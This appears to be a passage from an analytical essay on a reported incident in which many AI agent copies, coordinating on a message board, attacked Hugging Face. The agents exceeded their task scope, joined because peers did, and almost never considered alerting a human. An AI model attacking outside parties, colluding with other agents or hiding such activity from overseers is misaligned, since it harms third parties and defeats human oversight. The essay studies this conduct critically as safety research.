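Members of the group could have coordinated to stop the attack, as the reply to the crowds hypothesis suggests. They had the tools to do so. When one agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. Such vetoes restricted some of the group's methods but didn't change its aim. One agent also judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been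 on the board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside the scope of their task. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none did so.

Outside events ultimately limited what the agents could do. On 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

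### Whether the group was itself an agent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that groups may develop goals or capabilities that we cannot attribute to any single member. METR has fairly good evidence of this for capabilities. METR judged that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some experiments destroyed the agent that ran them.

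The case for a group goal is weaker. The wish to pass the scorer's test came from the tasks that OpenAI had given to individual agents, and that wish can explain most of what the group did. But the agents also influenced what others were willing to do. One wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond its intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If many agents joined because others had, the group partly caused the attack, even though no agent set out to attack Hugging Face.

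Researchers could test this by giving single agents the same task and access, but no messages from other agents. If the single agents rarely targeted outside companies, interaction between agents would be an essential part of the explanation. If they often did, working in a group would mainly have made the agents more effective.

A group that is an agent in its own right should also keep pursuing its goal when its members change. This group partly did, since agents handed on their work as their runs ended. But much of the continuity may have come from the model, because new agents with the same dispositions as their predecessors could act the same way without inheriting a plan. OpenAI reports that agents had already been using an improvised message board in training since May. When the company rebuilt the affected system in early July, it erased that board, and new agents soon created another.

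The group may also have been less coordinated than it appeared. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they worried that it might have overstated how well the agents coordinated.

### What copies can show about independent agents

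About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes them a poor sample of possible agents. If the decisions of every two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents tell us as much about agents in general as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about 10. If copies behave almost identically, it is close to 1. The actual correlation is unknown, but the number of participants clearly says more about the scale of the incident than about how common such behavior would be among different models.

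Copies also have reasons to cooperate that independent agents lack. They share habits from training, and each can expect the others to understand its messages and respond much as it would. An agent may also treat its own decision as evidence of what its copies will do, as several models did in the experiments by Kundu and colleagues. If every copy volunteers when its own chances are poor, each can do better on average, even if it cares only about its own task.

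The tournament with models from three companies is somewhat better evidence about independent agents, and its models also cooperated a great deal. But they all had instructions to maximize their own scores in a game where retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile, so the tournament does not show whether they would join forces to gain power. The experiments on peer preservation suggest that a model may help another even when they share no task. To test the crowds hypothesis directly, researchers would have to put agents with unrelated goals in one environment, vary the number of agents and the diversity of their goals separately, and see whether the means they pursued together became more general.

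The incident is still directly relevant to groups of copies, which may be the most common kind of group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that training an advanced system is very expensive but duplicating it is easy, so a developer can spread the cost over millions of copies. The people who use those copies may have quite different aims, but the copies still share the dispositions that made cooperation easy in July.

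Greater diversity might have protected outsiders. Suppose each of 30 independently designed agents had a 5% chance of reporting the attack to a human. The chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the 30 were copies that all made the same decision, it would still be 5%. Diversity may push a group toward more general goals, as in the crowds hypothesis, but it also makes it more likely that at least one agent will object and tell people outside the group.
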